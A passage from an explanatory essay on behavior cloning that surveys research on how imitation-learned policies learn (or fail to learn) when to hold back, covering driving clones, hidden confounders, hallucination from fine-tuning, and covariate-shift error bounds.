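In both mistakes, the clone repeats its previous action. Experts change what they are doing in only a small fraction of frames, so a clone that always continues as before scores very well on recordings. Regardless of how cautious the expert was, this clone looks reckless when the car is moving, because it never starts to brake, and timid when the car has stopped, because it never sets off.

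de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to what the clone could observe in simple control tasks and Atari games. The clones then needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never caught up. In the game Pong, the clone with the extra information predicted held-out expert actions better and played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which one clone saw the car's recent path and another didn't. The clone with the history predicted the recordings better but needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions. So memory, which solves the 84-frame wait in principle, can make matters worse in practice. As with the closed laptop in the cup example, a low loss on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem.

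To find the real cause, one has to change the suspected cause and see whether the expert's action changes. If someone switches the brake light on by hand, the expert drives on as before. This is the same idea as testing the cup robot on two scenes that differ only in the person's hand. de Haan and colleagues turned it into a training method:

- They train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of the inputs each time and telling the network which ones are hidden. With n inputs, this gives 2ⁿ candidate policies, each relying on a different set of possible causes.
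- They then either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidates disagree most, or let the candidates act and favor the ones that score well.

The method needs either an expert to question or a score from actual trials, and the recordings contain neither. The number of candidates also doubles with every added input, so the method is hard to apply to a camera image.

### Getting the car moving again

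Codevilla and colleagues tried a remedy that uses only the recordings. They trained the network's image-processing part to predict the car's speed as well. This requires visual clues such as free road ahead or the color of a traffic light, so the clone depends less on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and the team calls the method "not a final solution".

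Getting a car to move is easy if collisions don't count. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) included a car that always drove at constant speed. It never got stuck, but it hit another car in 71% of its trips. One of the paper's own variants got stuck in 77% of trips and collided in only 4%, so judging by collisions alone would have made it seem the most careful driver in the study. Chance can also push a clone toward either error. Codevilla and colleagues trained two models on the same data with different random seeds. One was more prone to hitting other cars, and the other tended to stop even when there was no threat.

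A clone that has learned the right conditions should make fewer errors of both kinds. Samsami and colleagues compressed each overhead view of the traffic into 128 numbers and used a statistical test to select the ones that helped predict the expert's future speed. Only two passed, and both mainly reflected the cars in front. A clone that set its speed from these two numbers got stuck in 6% of trips and collided in 14%, compared with 40% and 25% for an earlier method. But a version that used all 128 numbers did almost as well, with 4% and 18%, so the selection accounts for little of the improvement. It made more difference after the models had adapted to an unfamiliar town using 100 examples, when combined failures were 29% with selection and 38% without. The method also ignored traffic lights, on the grounds that there was usually a car in front near them, so the clone had learned to wait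 only when there was a car ahead.

In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) trained the clone on the expert's reasons for stopping. They criticize speed prediction for causing many collisions, probably because it overcorrects for inertia. The first stage of their model predicts whether the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and is trained on labels showing which of these applied. The second stage uses this prediction to set the steering, throttle and brake.

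In the training town, adding the first stage cut failures from inertia on empty streets from 17% to 1% and traffic-light violations from 38% to 14%. A general push toward boldness or caution could not have achieved both. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a clone can learn when to hold as well as how often. But in a new town with new weather, the violation rate was still 52%, down from 75%.

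Cultrera and colleagues also examined 50 trials in which the improved clone still got stuck at traffic lights. For each, they found the training images that most resembled the part of the scene the clone was attending to. In 56% of the cases where the light was green, the closest matches included a red light, and in another 18% they showed a pedestrian crossing. In many of these trials, the clone was apparently following the right rule but had misread the light. This looks the same as inertia from the outside, but the remedy is better vision. Pushing the car to move more readily would only make it run red lights.

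The labels were easy to produce because the reason for each of the expert's stops was available in the simulator. Recordings of human drivers usually show only that the car stood still, so someone would have to work out the reason for each stop afterward.

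## Can a clone learn when to hold back if it cannot see what the expert knew?

Sometimes an expert holds back because of a fact that was never recorded. Nobody can then work out the reason from the recording, and a clone has nothing to connect the restraint to.

### What a perfect clone learns

In a variant of the cup task, the person's hand is always out, but one time in ten they have just said "hang on". The operator hears this and waits. The robot has a camera but no microphone, so it cannot tell these moments from the others.

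Let o be the observation, here the camera image, and c the hidden fact, here whether the person is ready. For a given o, the average log loss is lowest when the clone gives each action a probability equal to its frequency in the recordings with that observation. This frequency depends on how often each value of c occurs and on what the expert does in each case:

π_clone(a | o) = Σ_c P(c | o) π_E(a | o, c),

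where π_E is the expert's policy. The perfect clone is therefore a weighted average of the expert's behavior across the hidden cases. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, use the same formula for recordings that mix several experts without labeling which one was acting. They stress that it describes the best case, in which the clone has infinite data.

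The operator never holds when the person is ready and always holds when they are not, so the clone's probability of holding is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Over 100 such moments, this gives:

| | Person ready (90) | Person not ready (10) | Total holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator holds | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Clone holds | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The clone matches the operator's overall rate of holding exactly, which meets the loose standard. But it still holds only 10% of the time when the person is not ready, so it fails the strict standard and pushes hot tea at them the other 90% of the time.

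More demonstrations only make the estimate of 0.1 more precise, and a larger network doesn't help either. No policy that sees only the image can get its average log loss below about 0.33, whereas one that could also hear the person could bring it close to zero. If the software always takes the most likely action, the clone never holds, even though the expert held about a tenth of the time.

Zhan and colleagues exploited this averaging. They trained two experts to reach a corner of a ten-by-ten grid while making a clone of the pair perform as badly as possible. Each step subtracted one point, so the best possible policy loses nine. The experts lost 15 on average, and their clone lost 45, even with a million recorded steps to learn from. Real experts don't try to make their clones fail, but the experiment shows that averaging two competent policies can produce an incompetent one.

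The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that a clone sampling from the mixture is in effect guessing the hidden fact, then acting as though it had observed it. The cup clone in effect guesses "ready" nine times in ten and moves just as confidently as the operator who heard the answer. The essay adds that this happens silently, with nothing in the clone's behavior to show that a fact is missing.

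### Self-delusion

A clone's memory includes the person's reactions, which could reveal whether they are ready, but it also includes the clone's own actions, which can mislead it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting error self-delusion.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on many such games, without being told where the prize was, learns two correct facts: the expert opens each box half the time, and the opened box always contains the prize. These facts predict the expert perfectly. When the model plays, however, it picks a box at random because it doesn't know where the prize is, and then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the true probability is one half.

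The error comes from treating its own choice as evidence. An expert's choice reveals where the prize is because the location caused the choice. The model's choice was random and reveals nothing. With θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The "do" marks an action as an intervention, meaning that the hidden fact did not cause it. The second formula drops the factor P(a | θ), so the model learns only from the effects of its action.

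A clone's restraint can depend heavily on whether it treats its past actions as its own or as the expert's. Suppose the cup robot has started to move, and the person pulls their hand back. People who are not ready do this 80% of the time, and people who are ready do it 5% of the time. Suppose also that the operator starts toward an unready person 1% of the time and toward a ready one 99% of the time. If the robot treats the start as its own intervention, the probability that the person is not ready rises from 10% to 64%, which is a good reason to stop. If it treats the start as the operator's, the probability is only about 2%. That figure is correct when the operator is in control, because the operator would rarely start without hearing a yes. An ordinary clone with memory learns this second inference, because the operator chose every past action in its training data.

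The result looks like the behavior of the driving clones that repeated their last action. Those clones relied on the wrong cue even though the right one was in the image, whereas this clone's input doesn't include the cause of the expert's action.

Ortega and colleagues simulated the effect with a five-armed slot machine. The expert knew which arm was best and pulled it 60% of the time. That arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In three runs of 20 pulls each, a model that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on the right arm once and on a wrong one twice. A model that treated them as interventions tried more arms and was mostly pulling the right one by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the same pattern follows from the formulas.

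Language models face the same problem because each word they produce becomes part of the text they predict from. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked.

### The causal remedy and where it is unnecessary

To use the second formula, a designer has to know which hidden facts influence the expert, and in practice nobody has a full list. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method that produces the right behavior without one, which they call counterfactual teaching:

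1. The learner predicts the expert's action and then takes an action of its own, sampled from that prediction.
2. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done in the same situation.
3. The learner pays the log loss on the expert's answer, and the run continues from the learner's own action.

The learner's history now contains its own actions, as it will in use, so it learns that they reveal nothing about the hidden fact. The procedure resembles DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which an expert also labels situations that the learner reaches. But DAgger was designed for covariate shift, and its advantage shrinks as the learner's predictions improve. Ortega and colleagues argue that when a fact is hidden from the learner, the bias remains however good the model is and however much data it has.

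Recordings alone can't supply these lessons. If the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that run. A larger dataset has the same defect. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called the problem open.

They also list cases that are unaffected. The two formulas agree if the learner sees everything that influenced the expert, and nearly agree if its observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. For example, if people who say "hang on" also raise a palm, the camera is enough. For a language model, a detailed request may reveal what the writer of the example response knew. The danger is greatest when observations are ambiguous and the learner can't collect more.

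### When a hidden fact does no harm

A clone can sometimes match the expert's results without seeing everything the expert knew. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) derives an exact criterion for when this is possible in a single decision, given a diagram of what causes what. The learner must see a set of facts that, once held fixed, leave the action's own effect as the only link between the expert's action and the outcome. If such a set exists, cloning the action from those facts reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes. If none exists, no policy can be guaranteed to do so from the diagram alone.

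So a hidden fact is harmless if it influences the expert but does not separately influence the outcome. For example, an operator may sometimes wait for a song to end before handing over the tea. A clone that cannot hear the song will wait at random instead, and the person is no worse off. The imitation succeeds by this criterion, although the clone has not learned when the operator waits. The criterion is less demanding than the strict standard because it concerns results.

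Zhang and colleagues illustrate how cloning can fail with a driver who watches the brake lights of the car ahead. Drones filming the highway record positions and speeds but not the lights. In a simplified version, the right action depends on whether the light agrees with the visible traffic, which it does half the time. The driver always chooses correctly and scores 1, while a perfect clone scores 0.5.

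Giving the clone more information can make its imitation worse. In a simulated version of the highway, a clone that used only the speed of the car ahead reproduced the driver's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.002 between the two distributions. When the clone also used the braking of a car in the next lane, the distance rose to 0.29. That car was reacting to both the hidden brake light and the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome, so including its braking created a misleading link between the driver's action and the result.

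Sometimes a learner can match the expert given the actual probabilities, even when the diagram alone doesn't guarantee it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the expert chooses between two actions and succeeds 82% of the time. A learner that always takes the more common action also succeeds 82% of the time, but a clone that copies the expert's mixture without the expert's information would succeed only about 70% of the time. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to series of actions, using the example of an image dataset that doesn't record car horns.

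### What a history can reveal

If a hidden fact stays the same throughout a run, the learner may be able to work it out. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compared cloning with methods that let the learner act during training. Both kinds of learner received the full history in a slot-machine problem with five arms and noisy feedback.

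The interactive learners matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Cloning worked in some settings and failed in others, and a small change in the noise could change the outcome. When it failed, the clone chose its first arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in one run out of five even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. Cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because the recordings then looked more like the learner's own trial and error.

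Swamy and colleagues also bound the average gap between learner and expert over a very long run. For an interactive learner, the gap is at most its eventual error multiplied by the performance lost in recovering from one mistake, so early errors matter less over time. For cloning, the bound adds up all the errors from the start, and they proved that the gap is that large in some problems.

The same difference appeared in simulated running robots. In one task, the expert knew the target speed, while the learner only saw whether it was running too fast or too slow. A few steps of history should have helped the learner find the target, but cloning with the last five steps did worse than cloning without them. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply when it used the history, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better.

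These results depend on a hidden fact that lasts and mistakes that the learner can undo. A person's habit of finishing the page first lasts, but a request to "hang on" may pass before any history reveals it. The slot-machine learner finds the right arm by pulling wrong ones, which does little harm, whereas the cup robot might learn that someone isn't ready by spilling tea on them. Moving the cup forward a few centimeters and watching the reaction would be a safer test, but the recordings don't contain one because the operator could hear the person and never needed it.

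Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) try to learn more from recordings alone. Their paper, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separates facts that the expert knew from disturbances that nobody knew at the time. In their example, an airline's experts set profit margins using their knowledge of holidays and events. The final ticket price also depends on operating costs, which the experts can't see, so a clone trained on prices confuses the two influences.

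The method assumes that a disturbance stops mattering after k steps. The history up to k steps ago is therefore unrelated to the present disturbance, but it still helps predict the present situation. The algorithm uses this older history to generate a plausible recent history and trains the policy on that instead of the recorded one. In the ticket simulation, with 40 recorded runs of 500 steps, this method did best, while ordinary cloning, with or without history, did about as badly as acting at random. When k was 20, the method lost most of its advantage because a history that old was little help in predicting current demand.

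Shao and colleagues bound the total gap to the expert over T steps by

T²(cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the training error, ν is larger when the older history is a weaker guide, and c measures how strongly the disturbance affects behavior. The last term, δ, measures how far the best guess from the history can be from what the expert knew. Better training reduces ε but not δ. The method also estimates the expert's average action given the history, so in the cup example it still produces a mixture unless the history shows whether the person is ready. Its other main assumption is that disturbances add to the expert's action. Shao and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails in healthcare, where knowing when to hold back matters a lot.

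### The expert's competence as a hidden fact

Experts also hold back because of what they don't know or can't do. These limits rarely appear in recordings, and the learner's limits are different anyway.

Suppose an expert can answer 950 of 1,000 questions and says "I don't know" to the other 50. The learner knows the answers to 600 of the 950. A clone that meets the strict standard by declining exactly those 50 will still attempt 350 questions it can't answer, so more than a third of its attempts will be guesses. In this case, copying the expert's conditions for declining is the wrong goal, because the learner should decline 400 questions. If the learner knew more than the expert, the clone would withhold answers it had.

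Physical skill raises the same problem. A surgeon with steady hands may proceed where a shakier robot should stop. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* gives the example of mental arithmetic. A person uses a calculator when their own arithmetic is unreliable, so a clone that is worse at arithmetic will use one too rarely. Both see the same sum, so the clone isn't missing any outside fact.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this reasoning to language models in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. He pictured a model's knowledge as a network of facts from its initial training, and fine-tuning as teaching the model how to use them. If the network already contains the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example with that answer teaches the model to state a fact it has. But if the model has never encountered the film *Solo*, an example that names *Solo* as the Han Solo spin-off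 teaches it to answer confidently without having the fact. The answer is true, but the people who write training examples don't know which facts the model has.

Schulman thought that cloning could teach a model to express doubt or admit an error, but not when to do so. He proposed teaching that with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers. He expected the same problem in models trained on the output of other models, where a student that knows less than its teacher learns to make things up more often. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument more fully and added that such a student may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but its teacher couldn't.

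Goldberg's readers raised two good objections. The first was that in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, an early assistant model, the versions with only supervised fine-tuning made up less than those with reinforcement learning, though another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The second was that fine-tuning can change all of a model's parameters, so it might teach the model the missing fact.

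### Tests with unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it doesn't know. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S factual questions in many different ways, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

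The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they did almost no harm. Harm came with longer training. Across all the datasets, accuracy on new questions closely followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U,

in percentage points, where K and U are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned. Learning unknown facts that made up a tenth of the dataset therefore cost about 0.8 points. In the extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

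This partly answers the second objection, since the model did eventually learn the missing facts but got worse at others. The result differs somewhat from what Schulman predicted. He was concerned about confident answers where the model has no knowledge, while much of the damage here was to facts the model had known. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model would have held back if it had learned how.

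*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when a model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still lower the loss by learning which answers are common among such questions, and that it then falls back on this "blind guess" for new unfamiliar questions. The mixture formula applies here too, with the expert's knowledge as the hidden fact.

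To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a multiple-choice dataset. In one, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. Both models still favored the right answer on familiar questions.

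A similar test on trivia separates how often a model declines from when it declines. Two models were trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers. In one model's training data, these answers were attached to questions it didn't know, and it declined more often as questions became less familiar. In the other's, they were scattered at random, and its answers did not vary with familiarity. An expert's refusals mark the limits of the expert's knowledge, which usually match the learner's only in part, so cloning an expert will usually fall somewhere between these two cases.

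*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that, after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of the answer it learned, even in irrelevant contexts. The paper notes that most earlier experiments used short factual questions and mixed different types of knowledge in training, so their numbers may not carry over to long answers or other tasks.

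Reinforcement learning can tie restraint to the learner's own knowledge, but only if "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues gave models 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it scored 0, they increasingly declined. Under the second scoring, the expected score for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being right, so answering beats declining only when p is above 60%. Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the training stages after pretraining often penalize "I don't know" as heavily as an error. He recommends scoring uncertainty at zero and errors below it. The 60% threshold applies to the learner's own chance of being right, which no recording of an expert contains.

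## What do the covariate-shift results prove about rare decisions to hold?

Even a learner that sees everything the expert saw can drift into unfamiliar situations once it starts to act. Theorists have proved how much average performance it can lose that way. Their theorems aren't about restraint, so the consequences for rare holds have to be derived from them.

### How one early mistake grows

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a clone's performance loss relative to its expert can grow with the square of the number of steps. Sokolov's lecture slides, *Behavioral Cloning* (2018), give an example with only three situations.

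In terms of the cup task, a run lasts T steps and starts in a situation where the expert holds. The expert then stays on course to the end, so the third situation, off course, never occurs in the recordings. The clone behaves perfectly on course, but in the starting situation it sets off too early with probability εT, which puts it off course. It then takes the wrong action at every remaining step. Each wrong action carries a one-point penalty.

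The opening situation makes up 1/T of the recorded steps, so the clone's error rate on the recordings is

εT × 1/T = ε.

In use, it loses T points with probability εT, so its expected loss is

εT × T = εT².

With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the clone sets off early in 10% of runs and loses 100 points per run on average. If the clone lost one point for each error and the error had no further effect, the average loss would be 0.1 points.

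No clone with this error rate can do worse. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most Tε, and it loses at most one point at each of the T steps, so its expected loss is at most T²ε. The example reaches this limit because all of the error falls on the first decision. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the case where errors are equally likely at every step. The first error then comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the clone loses all the remaining steps. With the same numbers, it loses about 48 points. The loss still grows quadratically, but the clone loses the most when it gets a decision to hold wrong at the start of a run.

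Sokolov also works through a case where the clone can recover. A program labels a sequence of items that all have the same correct label, and it mostly repeats its own previous label. At each step it has a probability ε of switching, from right to wrong or back again. For small ε, the expected number of errors is about ½T(T + 1)ε, where T is the number of items. With a 1% switching rate and 100 items, the exact formula gives about 29 errors, rather than the one error that a 1% rate might suggest. The driving clones that repeated their previous action had a similar weakness.

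### Situations that no demonstration contains

Ross and Bagnell's three-situation example starts from a clone with a given error rate, without specifying how many demonstrations would produce it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning makes no errors on this example after a single demonstration. One is enough because the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

They therefore asked how the loss depends on the amount of data. Their setting is tabular, meaning that there is a finite number of situations, |S|, and the clone learns each one separately. If the expert is deterministic (it always takes the same action in a given situation at a given step), the clone makes errors only in situations that the recordings never reached.

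Suppose a situation occurs at a certain step with probability p. The probability that it occurs in a new run but in none of the n demonstrations is

p(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is never more than about 0.37/n. Adding this up over all |S| situations gives an error rate of at most about 0.37|S|/n, and the quadratic argument turns that into an expected loss of order

|S|T²/n.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this order in the worst case, even if the expert says what to do in every situation the learner reaches over n runs. For a situation that never came up in those runs, the learner has no data on the expert's action or on where any action would lead.

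The bound is weak for long tasks. A run can lose at most T points, so the bound is informative only when the number of demonstrations, n, is larger than about |S|T. With ten situations and 1,000 steps, that threshold is around 10,000 demonstrations.

The term p(1 − p)ⁿ also shows how little very rare situations add to an average. With 200 demonstrations, the term is largest for a situation that occurs about once in 200 runs. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 runs is almost certainly missing from the data, yet it adds nearly 200 times less to the expected error than the once-in-200 situation, because the clone will hardly ever meet it. This weighting is reasonable if all mistakes are about equally bad, but the bound is little reassurance if the rare situation is a toddler reaching for the cup, where a mistake could be much worse than usual.

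### Counting runs instead of steps

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Under their conditions, the expected loss is of order

R · ln|Π| / n.

R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and n is the number of demonstrations. Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from, |Π| is the number of policies in that set, and ln|Π| measures how much information it takes to identify one. The number of steps doesn't appear separately.

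A short argument gives this bound when every candidate policy is deterministic. Take a candidate that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction q of runs. It agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). There are |Π| candidates, so the probability that any candidate this bad survives is at most |Π|e^(−qn). To keep that probability below δ, it is enough that

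q = ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

A clone that never departs from the expert during a run earns the same reward, and one that does depart loses at most R. The clone's expected loss is therefore at most Rq, where q is the probability that a run contains a mistake. For a given q, this bound doesn't depend on how many steps a run has or how long the clone stays off the expert's course after a mistake.

The proof is longer for candidates that assign probabilities to actions, and it relies on the log loss. Summed over a run, the log loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone reproduces all of the expert's actions in that run, so training on single steps is also training on whole runs. In the three-situation example, the faulty clone errs on only one in 10,000 steps, but its log loss is 0.105 higher than a perfect clone's on every demonstration. After 100 demonstrations, the total difference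 is more than ten.

The result needs several conditions, and each can fail:

- The candidates have to include the expert's own policy. If they don't, the policy with the lowest loss may still be wrong in many runs. Hidden information can cause this.
- The expert has to be deterministic. An operator who sometimes holds and sometimes moves in exactly the same situation adds a term that shrinks only with the square root of n.
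- The same parameters have to serve at every step. If the clone learns a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T.

The last condition explains why the result doesn't contradict Rajaraman and colleagues. Their tabular learner has a separate entry for every situation at every step. With |A| possible actions, ln|Π| is |S|T ln|A|, and R is T if each step can earn one point. Multiplying the two and dividing by n gives |S|T²/n again, apart from the factor ln|A|. A neural network that uses the same weights throughout a run avoids the factor of T that separate entries for each step add to ln|Π|.

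Foster, Block and Misra also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, learning from a live expert can't improve on cloning with log loss, even in well-behaved tasks.

### Two holds in a thousand steps

Suppose that holding is right on 2 steps in 1,000. A clone that never holds is 99.8% accurate. One that ignores the situation and holds with probability 0.002 at every step matches the expert's rate exactly, and its average log loss is

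−0.002 ln 0.002 − 0.998 ln 0.998 ≈ 0.014 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm. A perfect clone has a loss of zero, so learning exactly when to hold improves the average by only 0.014 nats per step. In the earlier log of 100 decisions, where 80 were holds, the clone that ignored the person lost about 0.50, roughly 35 times as much.

This makes rare restraint hard to see on a training curve. An engineer watching the average loss could easily mistake a gap of 0.014 for noise, and accuracy would be no more helpful.

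The run-level argument gives more reason to expect that the data can reveal the right rule. If every run has 1,000 steps and exactly two holds, the clone with the constant rate has only about a one in 1.8 million chance of reproducing a given run, so a single demonstration is strong evidence against it. Holds that are rare among steps but occur in every run should be learnable if the candidates include the right rule and training finds it.

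It is much harder if the holds are concentrated in a few runs. Let p be the fraction of runs that call for a hold, and f the fraction of those in which the clone fails to hold. Each failure is a departure from the expert, so pf can't exceed q, and the bound gives

f ≤ ln(|Π|/δ) / (np).

This inequality follows directly from the run-level argument, though Foster, Block and Misra don't state it. For a given guarantee on f, the number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to 1/p.

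Suppose there are a million candidate policies and δ is 5%, so that ln(|Π|/δ) is about 16.8. To guarantee that the clone misses at most a tenth of the holds, the team needs:

| Runs that call for a hold | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| All | about 170 |
| 5% | about 3,400 |
| 1% | about 17,000 |
| 0.1% | about 170,000 |

The first two rows can have the same share of holds among all steps. In 1,000-step runs, an expert who makes two one-step holds in every run and an expert who makes one forty-step wait in every twentieth run both average two hold steps per run, but the second pattern needs twenty times as many demonstrations.

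These figures are not forecasts. For a neural network with a million 16-bit parameters, ln|Π| is about 11 million, which makes the guarantee useless for any realistic dataset, yet real networks often need far less data than such counts imply. The dependence on 1/p is more robust, because the number of demonstrations needed just to record such a situation, roughly 3/p, grows at the same rate. A clone can avoid this requirement only if it can learn the same rule from other situations, for example by learning to watch the person's hand in ordinary handovers and then applying that to a rare kind of visitor.

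A small expected loss doesn't rule out recklessness either. If a hold is called for in 0.1% of runs, a clone that never holds and forfeits the whole reward in each of those runs loses 0.1% of R on average. With a million candidates, the theorem guarantees a loss that small with about 17,000 demonstrations, and this clone would satisfy the guarantee.

We can make the theorem reflect how bad a disaster is by giving the disaster a large negative reward. R then has to cover the range from the best run to the worst. If a scald is as bad as 1,000 good handovers are good, R is about 1,000 handovers. Guaranteeing an expected loss below a hundredth of one handover then takes about 1.7 million demonstrations. The training algorithm doesn't use these rewards, so they change the amount of data needed for the guarantee but not the clone.

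### Mistakes that the expert can't undo

DAgger, the usual remedy for covariate shift, relies on a live expert. How much it can be guaranteed to help depends on recoverability, written μ. This is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

μ = max [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over all situations s and actions a, and Q is the reward still to come if someone takes that action now and the expert does everything after it.

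DAgger's standard guarantee is of order μT ln|Π|/n. An older analysis of cloning, which counts errors step by step, gives RT ln|Π|/n. By that comparison, access to a live expert improves the guarantee by a factor of R/μ, which can be very large. The log-loss result for cloning removes the factor of T, leaving R ln|Π|/n, so DAgger's guarantee is better only if μ is less than R/T, the average reward per step.

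For example, suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each worth one point. Leaving out the common factor ln|Π|/n, the guarantees are:

| The costliest single error | μ | DAgger | Cloning, log loss | Cloning, older analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm drifts, and the expert loses one step correcting it | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The expert needs 50 steps to bring the cup back | 50 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
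| The tea spills at the first step, and the rest of the run is worthless | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

These are upper limits, so a larger number for DAgger means that the theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement over cloning, not that DAgger would perform worse.

If the expert can salvage a fraction v of a run's value after the worst possible error at its start, then μ = (1 − v)R. For an irreversible action, v is close to zero and μ approaches R. In the tabular setting, a live expert can reduce the loss from |S|T²/n to about μ|S|T/n, an improvement by a factor of T/μ. This factor falls to one, meaning no improvement, when a single action can ruin the whole run. Restraint often matters most for such actions, such as pouring hot tea on someone or deleting a customer's only copy of their data.

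Needless holding is usually easy to undo. If the cup robot waits a step too long, the expert can hand over the cup at the next step, and the delay loses about R/T in reward. If that were the only kind of error a clone could make, DAgger's guarantee would be as good as the one for cloning, and much better than the older one. The theory thus gives a stronger guarantee for live correction when the clone freezes than when it acts rashly. But μ is a maximum over all actions, so one disastrous option is enough to make the guarantee weak, however rarely the clone would choose it.

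These comparisons depend partly on what n counts, which here is whole runs that the expert has demonstrated or labeled. If n instead counts individual labeled situations, a learner that chooses which situations to ask about can need fewer labels when μ is low. This advantage also depends on mistakes being easy to repair.

Irreversibility can also make imitation easier, if the learner can find out where its actions lead. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a wrong action leads to a bad state with no return, as when a walking robot falls over. It analyzes adversarial imitation, which chooses a policy that matches the expert's in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. On these tasks, the expected loss is at most one point, regardless of the number of steps. After a fall, the learner differs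 from the expert at every later step, which can teach it the right action even in situations the expert never visited. To learn this way, the cup robot would need a simulator that models spills well.

### Three regimes

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides covariate-shift problems into three regimes, according to what a learner needs in order to avoid compounding errors.

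In the easy regime, the candidate policies include the expert's, so more demonstrations are enough to make the clone converge on the expert. Covariate shift disappears as it does, and the loss from cloning grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

In the Goldilocks regime, no policy available to the learner matches the expert exactly, but the expert's runs cover every situation the learner will reach, in the sense that the learner visits none more than C times as often as the expert does. The learner can then use the existing demonstrations and a simulator without querying the expert again. Rajaraman and colleagues found a related benefit in the tabular setting, where knowing exactly how actions change the situation reduces the loss from order |S|T²/n to at most |S|T^(3/2)/n.

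In the hard regime, the learner reaches situations the expert never visits. Neither the demonstrations nor a simulator shows what the expert would do there, so someone has to ask the expert.

Restraint tends to push a task toward the hard regime because it raises the ratio C. Suppose the expert's arm is halfway to an unready person in 0.1% of recorded steps, perhaps because the person changed their mind, and a careless clone spends 10% of its time there. C is then at least 100, so an error rate measured at 0.05% on the recordings could be 5% in use. A more careful expert would be in that position less often, which makes C larger. If the expert never gets into that position, as in the original cup recordings, C is infinite.

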